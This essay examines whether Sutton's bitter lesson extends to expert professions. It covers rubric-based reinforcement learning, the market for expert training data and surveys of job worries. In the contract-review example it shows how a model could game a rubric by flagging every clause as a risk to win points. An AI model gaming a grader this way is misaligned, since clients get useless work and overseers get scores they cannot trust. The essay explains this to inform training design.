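# The bitter lesson and the automation of expert professions

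## The bitter lesson and its extension to expert work

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on his website, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that in artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field, and by a large margin. A general method, such as search or learning, improves with more computation and is not designed for one particular field. Sutton was writing for AI researchers about how they should spend their time, but other writers have since applied the thesis to human work. The strongest version, the extended claim, is that the bitter lesson will eventually reach the judgement of every expert profession, meaning every occupation that requires long training and whose members earn their living by judgement, often under a licence.

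### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known form of this trend. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

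He gives four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results how good a position is. In speech recognition, statistical models won a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, beating programs that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract but did much less computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features from images replaced early programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes.

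Search means generating many candidate moves or answers and evaluating them. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples or earn better results. Sutton singles out these two because they seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He sees the same pattern in all four fields: researchers build in knowledge, which helps at first and pleases them, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He concludes that the world and the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

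Every contest in the essay is between two ways of building a machine. Sutton mentions Kasparov, but the losers he has in mind are the chess programmers who relied on human knowledge. His thesis is therefore far from a claim about employment, since a method can beat its rival and still do the job worse than a person. Statistical speech recognizers outperformed rule-based ones for decades while still transcribing worse than a competent typist. A machine can also outperform people without using the methods Sutton favors. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division, and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen remarks in his notes on the essay that no one uses deep learning to build one.

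### The premises of the extended claim

Getting from AI research to the professions therefore takes further assumptions. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Our Bitter Lesson About Work*, a newsletter essay, is candid about this and calls the application to jobs his own extension of Sutton. Written out, the extended claim has five premises:

1. General methods that use more computation have won in AI research.
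2. Such methods can learn professional judgement in the way they learned Go or speech.
3. Each profession's work can have data to learn from and a measurable goal.
4. Computation keeps growing.
5. Clients will use a machine that is as good as the professional and cheaper.

### Does built-in knowledge always lose?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main complaint was that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, where Sutton no longer counted it. Convolutional networks, the vision systems Sutton cites, work so well because their designers built them to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and collect and label the images. Brooks wanted the comparison to count everything a solution requires, including human design and electricity.

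Deep Blue is also a less pure example of the bitter lesson than it looks. According to Nielsen, it evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid. AlphaZero, which DeepMind released twenty years later, started from the rules alone and fits Sutton's account much better. But Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

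The evidence from physics is harder for Sutton to absorb. Take a network that predicts the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If someone rotates the molecule, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network, which specialists call equivariance, or can leave it out and let the network pick it up from rotated examples. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks of both kinds on 34 million molecular samples. In each case the error $L$ fell as a power of the training computation $C$:

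$$L \approx F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $F$ is a constant and $\gamma$ measures how fast the error falls. The symmetric networks had a larger $\gamma$, and it was larger again for those that represented the symmetry in more detail. If built-in symmetry had only lowered $F$, a fixed multiple of extra computation would make up for leaving it out at any scale, and Sutton's advice would still hold. But setting the two error curves equal shows that, to match a symmetric network trained with computation $C$, an unconstrained one needs an amount proportional to $C^{\gamma_s/\gamma_u}$, where $\gamma_s$ belongs to the symmetric network and $\gamma_u$ to the other. Since that exponent is greater than one, the multiple of extra computation needed grows with scale, which is the opposite of what Sutton's pattern predicts.

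This result covers one task at moderate scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped enlarging their models when they filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte chip, and they left out standard transformers, the architecture behind language models, because training was unstable. By contrast, the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, found they could do without built-in rotational symmetry and dropped it for simplicity. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) describes models without it as increasingly common in atomic simulation, though they may take longer to train. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, review the conflicting results and consider "always build it in" and "never build it in" equally unhelpful as rules.

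So general methods tend to win, but not always. The exceptions probably do little to help the professions. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rotational symmetry is exact and can be written in one line, but a physician's impression that a patient looks unwell is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. An engineer can hardly build such knowledge into a network.

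Even if specialized machines beat general ones, that would not protect human specialists from automation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, from tables to proteins, and found no general replacement of specialized models by language models once researchers tested whether a model handled the structure of its data. Separate research communities kept adding specialized parts back. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes what engineers need to know from what a system should focus on. Engineers need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins. If each field needs its own data and engineering, automation will reach the professions one at a time rather than all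 at once, in an order that depends on where engineers choose to work.

### The AI fallacy

In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind (2018) make the fullest argument that machines can acquire professional judgement. They start from a mistake they made in the 1980s, when they worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. Their Latent Damage System of 1988 worked out whether a particular British statute covered a user's case and when the user's time to sue ran out. They built it with Phillip Capper, the leading authority on that statute, by having him explain how he reasoned. Their mistake was to assume that a machine could do expert work only if an expert could explain how to do it. A chess champion cannot explain his play beyond a few tips and an appeal to intuition, so they concluded that no machine would beat one.

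Deep Blue could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player considers perhaps a hundred in a whole turn, and it beat Kasparov without needing him to explain how he played. The Susskinds named their old assumption the "AI fallacy", the belief that a machine can reach expert level only if it copies how experts think. They argue that professionals commit it when they say that their work takes judgement and that machines have none. The Susskinds think it is better to ask what problem judgement solves. They answer that it solves uncertainty, because people consult a professional when their situation is unclear and they do not know what to do. A machine may handle uncertainty in its own way. Their example is a Stanford system that compares a photograph of a skin lesion with 129,450 past cases, and that matched leading dermatologists in telling whether a lesion was cancerous.

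This refutes one argument that machines cannot replace experts, the argument that expert knowledge is tacit. It does not show that a machine can learn any particular judgement. Without the expert's explanation, a machine needs something else to learn from, and in the skin-lesion case it had a large set of past cases with known answers.

"Judgement" also covers more than coping with uncertainty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that people conflate two meanings of the word, and it distinguishes preference-setting, which means specifying goals and payoffs. *Automating the Professions*, a hostile review of the Susskinds' book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, emphasizes this part of professional work. Lawyers owe zeal to the client and candour to the court, and doctors weigh a longer life against a better one. The reviewer sees no single measure of success in such work and adds that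 defining the task is often part of the job. More past cases would help a machine predict what doctors usually recommend to a dying patient, but there is no set of correct answers for what a particular patient ought to choose.

### Data, goals and the garbage can

A 2025 exchange addressed whether every profession can supply data and a measurable goal. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick contrasts Sutton's thesis with the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which decisions result from problems, solutions and decision-makers coming together by chance. He illustrates the model with Ruthanne Huising's research on teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found duplicated effort, semi-official ways of getting things done and whole processes whose output nobody used, and one chief executive put his head down on the table when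 a manager took him through the map.

Conventional automation stalls in an organization like that because somebody has to write the process down first. Mollick suggests that learning could make this step unnecessary. A company would define what a good sales report looks like, train an AI on that outcome, and let it work out how to produce one. He compared two agents, AI systems that carry out many-step work on their own. The makers of Manus had written hundreds of lines of detailed instructions for it, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by rewarding good final results. Mollick asked both for a chart of chess ratings over time. ChatGPT agent found more credible sources, and when he asked for the chart as a spreadsheet, its version worked and Manus's had errors. One request to two products is thin evidence, and Mollick himself does not say whether the bitter lesson will hold in garbage-can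 organizations. A later anecdote from Zinner points the same way. He spent much of 2026 writing instructions to teach an agent his standards for slides, then noticed that the slides from colleagues with no such instructions had also clearly improved.

Drew Breunig's reply, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), points out that success is easy to judge in Sutton's examples. A win at chess is unambiguous, a transcript either matches the speech or doesn't, and people can label most pictures. Most organizations Breunig has met struggle to state their objectives, and the metrics they adopt are easy to game. A trick that wins at chess still achieves the goal, but an agent that finds a trick for scoring well on "quality of sales report" may have produced nothing useful.

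Much therefore depends on how quickly and cheaply a piece of work can be verified. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts a junior analyst's market research, which is largely measurable and gets feedback almost at once, with a venture capitalist's bet on a new company, which may take a decade to prove right or wrong. It predicts that the venture capitalist's work will take longer to automate. Slow feedback is also a problem because the world may change before it arrives. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the bitter lesson assumes endless data from a stable source, and that simple methods with built-in domain knowledge do better when conditions change. Sutton does not state this condition, though the rules of chess and Go meet it.

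This premise looks the weakest of the five when applied to *every* profession. It is also the most likely to be true of some tasks and false of others within the same profession. Experts can change which tasks it is true of, because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out, when they check machine output, their checks become training data.

### Computation, capital and clients

Growth in computation has held up better than critics expected in 2019, when Brooks cited reports that the doubling time for a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects the trends behind this growth to continue through 2030. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improved much more slowly, by about 49% a year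 between 2023 and 2025 after inflation, while training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. Together these two rates give roughly fivefold growth (3.5 × 1.49), so, allowing for the different periods, most of the growth comes from larger budgets. Sutton expected more computation because it gets cheaper, but for now the extension of his argument to expert work depends at least as much on investors' willingness to keep paying for it.

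The economist Joy Buchanan, writing for Econlib in February 2026, makes capital central to her reading of Sutton. She compares spending on AI to the Manhattan Project, which people doubted because it seemed too expensive. She accepts that scaling works, but draws on Joshua Gans's model of "jagged" AI, which does well on one request and fails on a similar one. In the model, more scale shrinks the average gap in the system's knowledge, but gaps remain, and users encounter wide gaps more often than the average suggests because wide gaps cover more of the possible requests. Buyers care about reliability on their own task but see only overall benchmark scores. Buchanan infers that firms will still need human oversight, that capital and labour remain complements, and that AI will not end human jobs.

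That last step is too quick, because human experts also make errors that nobody saw coming. We can conclude little from the persistence of machine errors until someone compares them with human errors and asks who can catch each kind. Brent Buckner, one of Buchanan's readers, objected instead that the leading laboratories are also trying to automate AI research, which would shrink the human contribution she relies on.

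The Susskinds think many clients would switch to a machine that matched a professional at a lower price, because most people cannot afford first-rate professionals now. They note that almost 48 million Americans already used online tax software. They also ask whether there are tasks that machines ought not to perform even if they can, such as passing a life sentence or deciding to turn off life support. A legislature that decides that such tasks exist can require a human to do them, however good the machine becomes.

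In *Human-Pilled*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but argues that expertise will keep its value by giving AI focus. His company's technology chief asked an AI whether an overloaded team needed another hire, and it agreed that the team did. When he had it consult the company's library of expert writing, it instead recommended auditing the team's repetitive work. O'Reilly has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells expert knowledge. By his own account, much of the library was already in the model, so a later model might consult the right book without being prompted.

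### Tasks, jobs and "eventually"

Even if all five premises hold, they support a conclusion about tasks, not jobs. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as reading a scan or drafting a clause. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer or client pays one person to do. A machine automates a task when it does the task in place of a person, and augments a person when it makes them more productive at it. Many forecasts rest on exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. High exposure is compatible with either automation or augmentation, and it doesn't show whether the occupation will shrink.

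One reason is that demand for professional work can grow even as machines take over some of it. A review in the Los Angeles Review of Books cites the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of paralegals rose robustly while software that did their work of searching legal documents grew into a billion-dollar business. The reviewer argues that to assume otherwise is to treat the amount of work as fixed. The Susskinds deny that they make this assumption. They expect professionals to move to new tasks in the medium run, but see no guarantee that people will be better than machines at those tasks too, and they expect substitution by machines to dominate in the long run.

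*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also draws on work by Autor and Thompson, in which automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks the machine takes. Automating the least expert tasks leaves a job that demands more expertise than before, while automating the most expert tasks leaves one that demands less. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, expects jobs to change radically but does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

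The word "eventually" also makes the extended claim vague about timing. Nielsen makes the same complaint about Sutton's "ultimately", which could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, and so gives no guidance on what to do in the meantime. The vagueness matters more for the extended claim, since a trainee surgeon needs to know about the next forty years in particular. The claim also cannot be refuted, because whenever a machine falls short of a professional, a defender can answer that enough computation is not yet available. The opposite claim, that no machine will ever do a certain kind of work, is easier to refute, because a single machine that does the work would disprove it.

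Narrower versions of the extended claim can be tested and found false. One is that machines will meet a given standard on a given task by a given date. Another is that their performance will rise with computation and pass that of experts where verification is quick, but stall where verification is slow or people disagree about the goal. If machines kept stalling on tasks with plentiful data, quick verification and an agreed goal while computation grew several-fold a year, the extended claim would be hard to defend, however "eventually" is defined.

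## How professional work is turned into training data

The third premise of the extended claim is that each profession's work can have training data and a measurable goal. Whether this holds depends partly on money, because AI developers can pay professionals to supply both. Developers first train a language model on text that professionals have already published, then on examples that professionals write for the purpose. Finally, the model practises tasks, and its results are judged by experts' criteria.

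### From text to practice

Pretraining uses trillions of words of text, mostly from the internet. The text is split into words and word fragments, and the model predicts each one from those before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives the actual next fragment a higher probability. Predicting the next line of a court judgment or a treatment guideline takes some knowledge of law or medicine, so the model learns a good deal of both. But professionals mostly publish finished work, and their drafts, phone calls and reasons for rejecting the first plan rarely reach the internet.

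Next, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to reproduce them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, quickly teaches a model what a legal memo or a discharge summary should look like. But it is expensive because every example takes an expert's time. Each example also shows one good answer without showing what makes other answers bad.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, as long as the program can distinguish good results from bad ones. A machine can therefore learn a skill that no expert can explain. The Susskinds assumed in the 1980s that this was impossible.

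Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper from the fund manager Vanguard, explain how one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns scores into changes to the model. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts earns the score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

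where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. A positive advantage makes every word of the attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes every word less probable. A mediocre attempt therefore gains if the others in its group are worse.

Automatic checks are the cheapest source of scores. A program can compare a result with the known answer, run tests on a piece of software or check a formal proof. Such checks usually award one point for success and nothing for failure, which causes trouble on hard tasks. If every attempt in a group fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a wasted group is

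$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each of eight attempts at a task has a 10% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail, and a pass/fail score can't distinguish between them. With a finer-grained score, fewer groups of attempts are useless for training, because the score can still rank one failure above another.

### Scoring work that no program can check

Most professional work has no automatic check, so developers use rubrics, which are weighted lists of the things a good answer should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. A second language model, the judge, decided which items an attempt met. In the simplest version the reward for an attempt $y$ is the weighted share of items it meets:

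$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j(y)$ is 1 if the attempt meets the item and 0 otherwise. An automatic check is a rubric with one item.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers and 34.8% when trained on attempts graded against physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that a stronger language model had derived from reference answers worked about as well, at 35.9%. When the stronger model wrote rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from a judge that only compared each attempt with a reference answer. The rubric-based scores come from a variant of the training in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave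 one overall mark.

HealthBench probably overstates the benefit of rubrics, because it also uses rubrics to grade answers. In the study's main comparison, the same OpenAI model judged both the practice attempts and the final answers. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, rubrics still beat a judge's 1-to-10 rating alone, but by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

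The Vanguard method needs less expert time. Specialists graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into a four-item rubric, which a judge model applied throughout training. Combining this rubric with automatic measures gave the model something to learn from in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and improved search results by up to about 6%. The paper is about financial services, but the experiment used a general set of questions, so it doesn't show that 100 examples are enough to capture a financial specialist's judgement.

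### A contract review with a ten-item rubric

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A small furniture maker asks for a memo on the risks in a three-year contract for stock-control software. A lawyer has read the contract and written the rubric below, and a judge model has used it to score two attempts at the memo.

| What the memo should do | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
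| Find that the supplier's liability stops at one month's fees | 5 | Yes | No |
| Find that a schedule lets the supplier resell the client's data | 4 | No | No |
| Find that the contract renews itself for another three years | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Cite no clause or legal authority that does not exist | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Find that the supplier can raise prices without limit | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Propose new wording for each serious risk | 3 | Yes | No |
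| Identify the governing law and the courts for disputes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Rank the risks by seriousness | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Separate legal points from the client's business decisions | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fit on two pages, in plain English | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **30** | **22** | **18** |

Attempts A and B each meet seven of the ten items, but A meets items with more weight, so its reward is 22/30, or 0.73, while B's is 0.60. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.067, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. Training then makes all of A's wording slightly more probable and all of B's slightly less probable, including B's correct paragraph on the governing law. Such accidents average out only over many contracts, leaving the habits that tend to earn points, such as looking for a liability cap. If the reward had been pass-or-fail, based on whether a senior lawyer would send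 the memo, both memos would probably have failed, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

Neither memo mentions the data clause, so the model can't learn to look for it from this comparison. At least one attempt in the group has to mention the clause, perhaps by luck. This is one reason developers sample more attempts and start from a model that already has some competence with contracts.

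The rubric also has gaps. Suppose the contract gives the furniture maker no right to a copy of its own stock records when the contract ends, and the lawyer who wrote the rubric didn't notice. A memo that points this out gets no extra points. A good adviser might also ask whether the owner plans to sell the business within three years, because such a plan would change the advice, but the rubric gives no points for asking.

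A model can also exploit the rubric. A third attempt might flag every clause and schedule in the contract as a serious risk and attach stock replacement wording to each. It would meet the first seven items and fail only the last three, scoring 25/30, or 0.83. In a group with A and B, its advantage would be about +1.2, while A's would fall from +1 to about +0.1. Training would then push the model towards memos like this one, which would be useless to the client.

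The lawyer can add an item that penalizes false alarms, but only after somebody has noticed the trick. As precautions, Bansal and colleagues check the rubric against expert grades before training and penalize the model for drifting far from its starting version. The drift penalty helps against garbled text, but would do less against a fluent memo that raises false alarms. Automatic checks also miss some errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical arguments, which a check of the final answer would not catch.

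### Simulated workplaces

A lawyer who writes a memo also has to find the latest draft, notice that an email from the client contradicts it, and send the result to the right person. To train models on such sequences, developers build simulated workplaces, which are copies of ordinary office software where an agent can make mistakes without affecting a real client. The start-up Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose before the data company Mercor bought it in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). A program can confirm that the agent sent the right file to the right address, and a judge model can score the advice in the file against a rubric.

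### The market for expertise

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business after AI developers repeatedly asked it to find professionals who could produce training data. In November 2026 investors valued it at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put annualized revenue above $2 billion in June. AI laboratories have been the main buyers so far, but Mercor now also sells other companies custom tests that measure whether an agent can do their work.

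Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work each week, according to the Chinese news feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026).

The highest advertised rates are comparable to professional fees. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Most offers are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median hourly rates that different platforms advertised on 4 December 2026:

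| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |

The rates differ partly because platforms recruit in different countries. They are also advertised rates, and annual earnings depend on how long the work lasts. The Chinese feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took several hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project paused after her second day, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

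Foody, who sells specialized knowledge, argues that demand for it grows as models become more capable. The market could grow even if the people in it have short careers. The journalist Josh Dzieza, in an extract on Longreads, thinks the number of data workers may keep rising while each gig lasts only until machines can mimic it.

### Does this confirm the bitter lesson?

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his thesis. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. They may run out of human data, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In that case, the bitter lesson would apply to language models as it did to chess programs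 that relied on expert rules.

Sutton's deeper objection concerns goals. A model trained to predict text learns what a person would say, but gets no feedback on whether saying it was right. An agent that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts, for as long as it is in use. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a starting point from which it can get some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can build on those, as in models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it and "get their lunch eaten" by those with more scalable methods.

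In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) later conceded that current models do not learn continually and that the supply of human data cannot grow as fast as computation. But he thinks imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, and he compares pretraining to fossil fuels, as a necessary intermediate stage. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that Patel and Sutton were partly discussing different things, because Patel had science and engineering in mind while Sutton's model of intelligence was a human infant.

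For the professions, the dispute depends on whether a rubric only states the goal or also contains expert knowledge. The rules of Go determine who has won, but in contract review a lawyer has to define success. If the rubric only states what the client wants, it serves the same purpose as the rules of Go and is consistent with Sutton's argument. But the invented rubric also contains a lawyer's knowledge of where to look for risks in a contract, which is much closer to the hand-built chess features that Sutton criticizes.

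Whether that matters in practice depends on how much expert input each improvement needs. The evidence above suggests that this amount is falling but has not reached zero. Vanguard made 100 expert grades last a whole training run, and machine-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when they had reference answers to draw on. Mercor's growth indicates that laboratories still buy a great deal of human input. So far the approach looks like a hybrid, as Deep Blue was, in which models improve through computation while people define much of what counts as success.

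### Experts who train their replacements

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which all work produces data as a by-product. For each task, firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper. More data on a task makes machines better at it, so in the model labour "trains its own replacement".

How far automation goes depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another ($\sigma$) and how strongly extra data raises the productivity of machines ($\eta$). If $\sigma \le 1/\eta$, machines eventually take over every task. The economy cannot do without tasks that have little data, so those tasks continue to be done and their data build up. If $\sigma > 1/\eta$, investment can concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep the rest indefinitely. With $\eta = 0.5$, the threshold is $\sigma = 2$. Long-run wages stagnate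 when automation is complete but keep growing when it is partial.

Data from one task may also help machines with similar tasks, as contract review might help with drafting. If chains of such spillovers link all tasks, full automation eventually follows whatever the two numbers are, but it would still take a long time. If the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly, and people keep doing some tasks that machines could do because people are cheaper.

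Treating data as a by-product of work suits call transcripts and case files better than rubrics, which laboratories have to buy from experts. Laboratories have little reason to buy rubrics for a rare task that few customers would pay to have a machine perform. The model may therefore overestimate how quickly data accumulate in small specialities.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts checking at the centre. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computation and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. The two costs divide work into four zones:

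| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The paper predicts that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of verifying it, and that more work will therefore move into the "runaway risk zone", where firms gain by using output that nobody has properly checked. Experts could work as checkers, but they face what the paper calls the "codifier's curse". Each senior professional has good reason to sell their knowledge, even though doing so helps train their replacement. One lawyer's refusal of a contract to write rubrics changes little, because the platform can hire another lawyer.

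Checkers may also become scarce, since people acquire expertise through the routine work that machines take over first. Having one AI check another would save human time, but according to the paper, the two may share blind spots. The same risk applies to the judge models that score attempts against rubrics.

### Work with few records or slow feedback

Office work done on a computer is the easiest to record. Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI expects to train AI on recordings of how professionals in every field handle daily work on their devices. A screen recording captures an accountant's spreadsheet, but not a nurse's hands-on care or a conversation in a corridor. Other records, such as a lawyer's private advice to a client, are unavailable because they are confidential.

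A count of existing tests gives a rough idea of the imbalance. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 208 of 923 American occupations had at least one task with five or more test prompts. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. The count leaves out private training sets and tests that models have already mastered, and Mercor sells the kind of test that would fill the gaps. Models do well in the areas Mercor has chosen to cover. The leading model scored 75.5% on long banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

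Slow feedback is harder to overcome with money. The furniture maker will not learn whether the liability clause mattered unless the software fails, which may take years or never happen. A teacher's influence, a pension plan and advice on preventing disease take even longer to judge, and by then other causes have affected the result. Developers can still write a rubric for such work, but its score measures whether experts approve of the work now. If the experts share a mistaken belief about what helps pupils or patients, training will reward the model for repeating it, and more computation will not correct the error until somebody collects data on the outcomes.

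## Past claims that some work was safe from machines

People have been predicting for decades which work machines will leave to them, and some of those predictions are old enough to check. Many come from professionals who think their own work is special. Others come from economists who sorted tasks and occupations by what computers could do. Both groups declared some work safe that machines later took over, and the economists also predicted that machines would threaten some occupations that kept growing.

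### Other people's jobs

Most Americans expect machines to take over a lot of work, but far fewer expect to lose their own jobs to them. The gap appears in Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016), the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

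| Poll | Jobs in general | Own job |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2016 | Two-thirds expect machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years | 80% of workers expect their job to exist in its current form in 50 years |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, December 2025 | 60% expect AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry | 10% worry about losing their job to AI |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 30% of the employed worry that AI may make their job obsolete |

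Both kinds of worry are growing. The share of people who fear for their own job doubled in a year in the Boston survey and rose from 21% to 30% in Quinnipiac's. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany in *The End of Work Feels Near*, research they first circulated before ChatGPT existed. But Jacobs (2026), who surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries for *What is Work For?*, found that the pattern isn't universal. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and Indian workers thought the reverse. Jacobs also found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI at least somewhat likely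 to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In Pew's 2016 poll, manual workers had been the more worried group.

People can predict that AI will reduce the number of jobs, expect to keep their own, and be right about both. If AI eliminates one job in five, there will be fewer jobs, but four workers in five will still have theirs. So far, most people who felt safe have not lost their jobs to AI. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The survey left out anyone who was out of work, so the true share is probably higher.

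### The exceptionalism trap

In 2025 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggested on a podcast that venture capital might be among the last jobs that people still do. According to Fortune, he said that much of the job is psychology, such as working out how founders react under pressure and keeping them from falling apart, and that a firm's value lies largely in its relationships. He hedged ("I don't want to be definitive") and accepted that AI may become better at picking investments, which he called a small part of the job.

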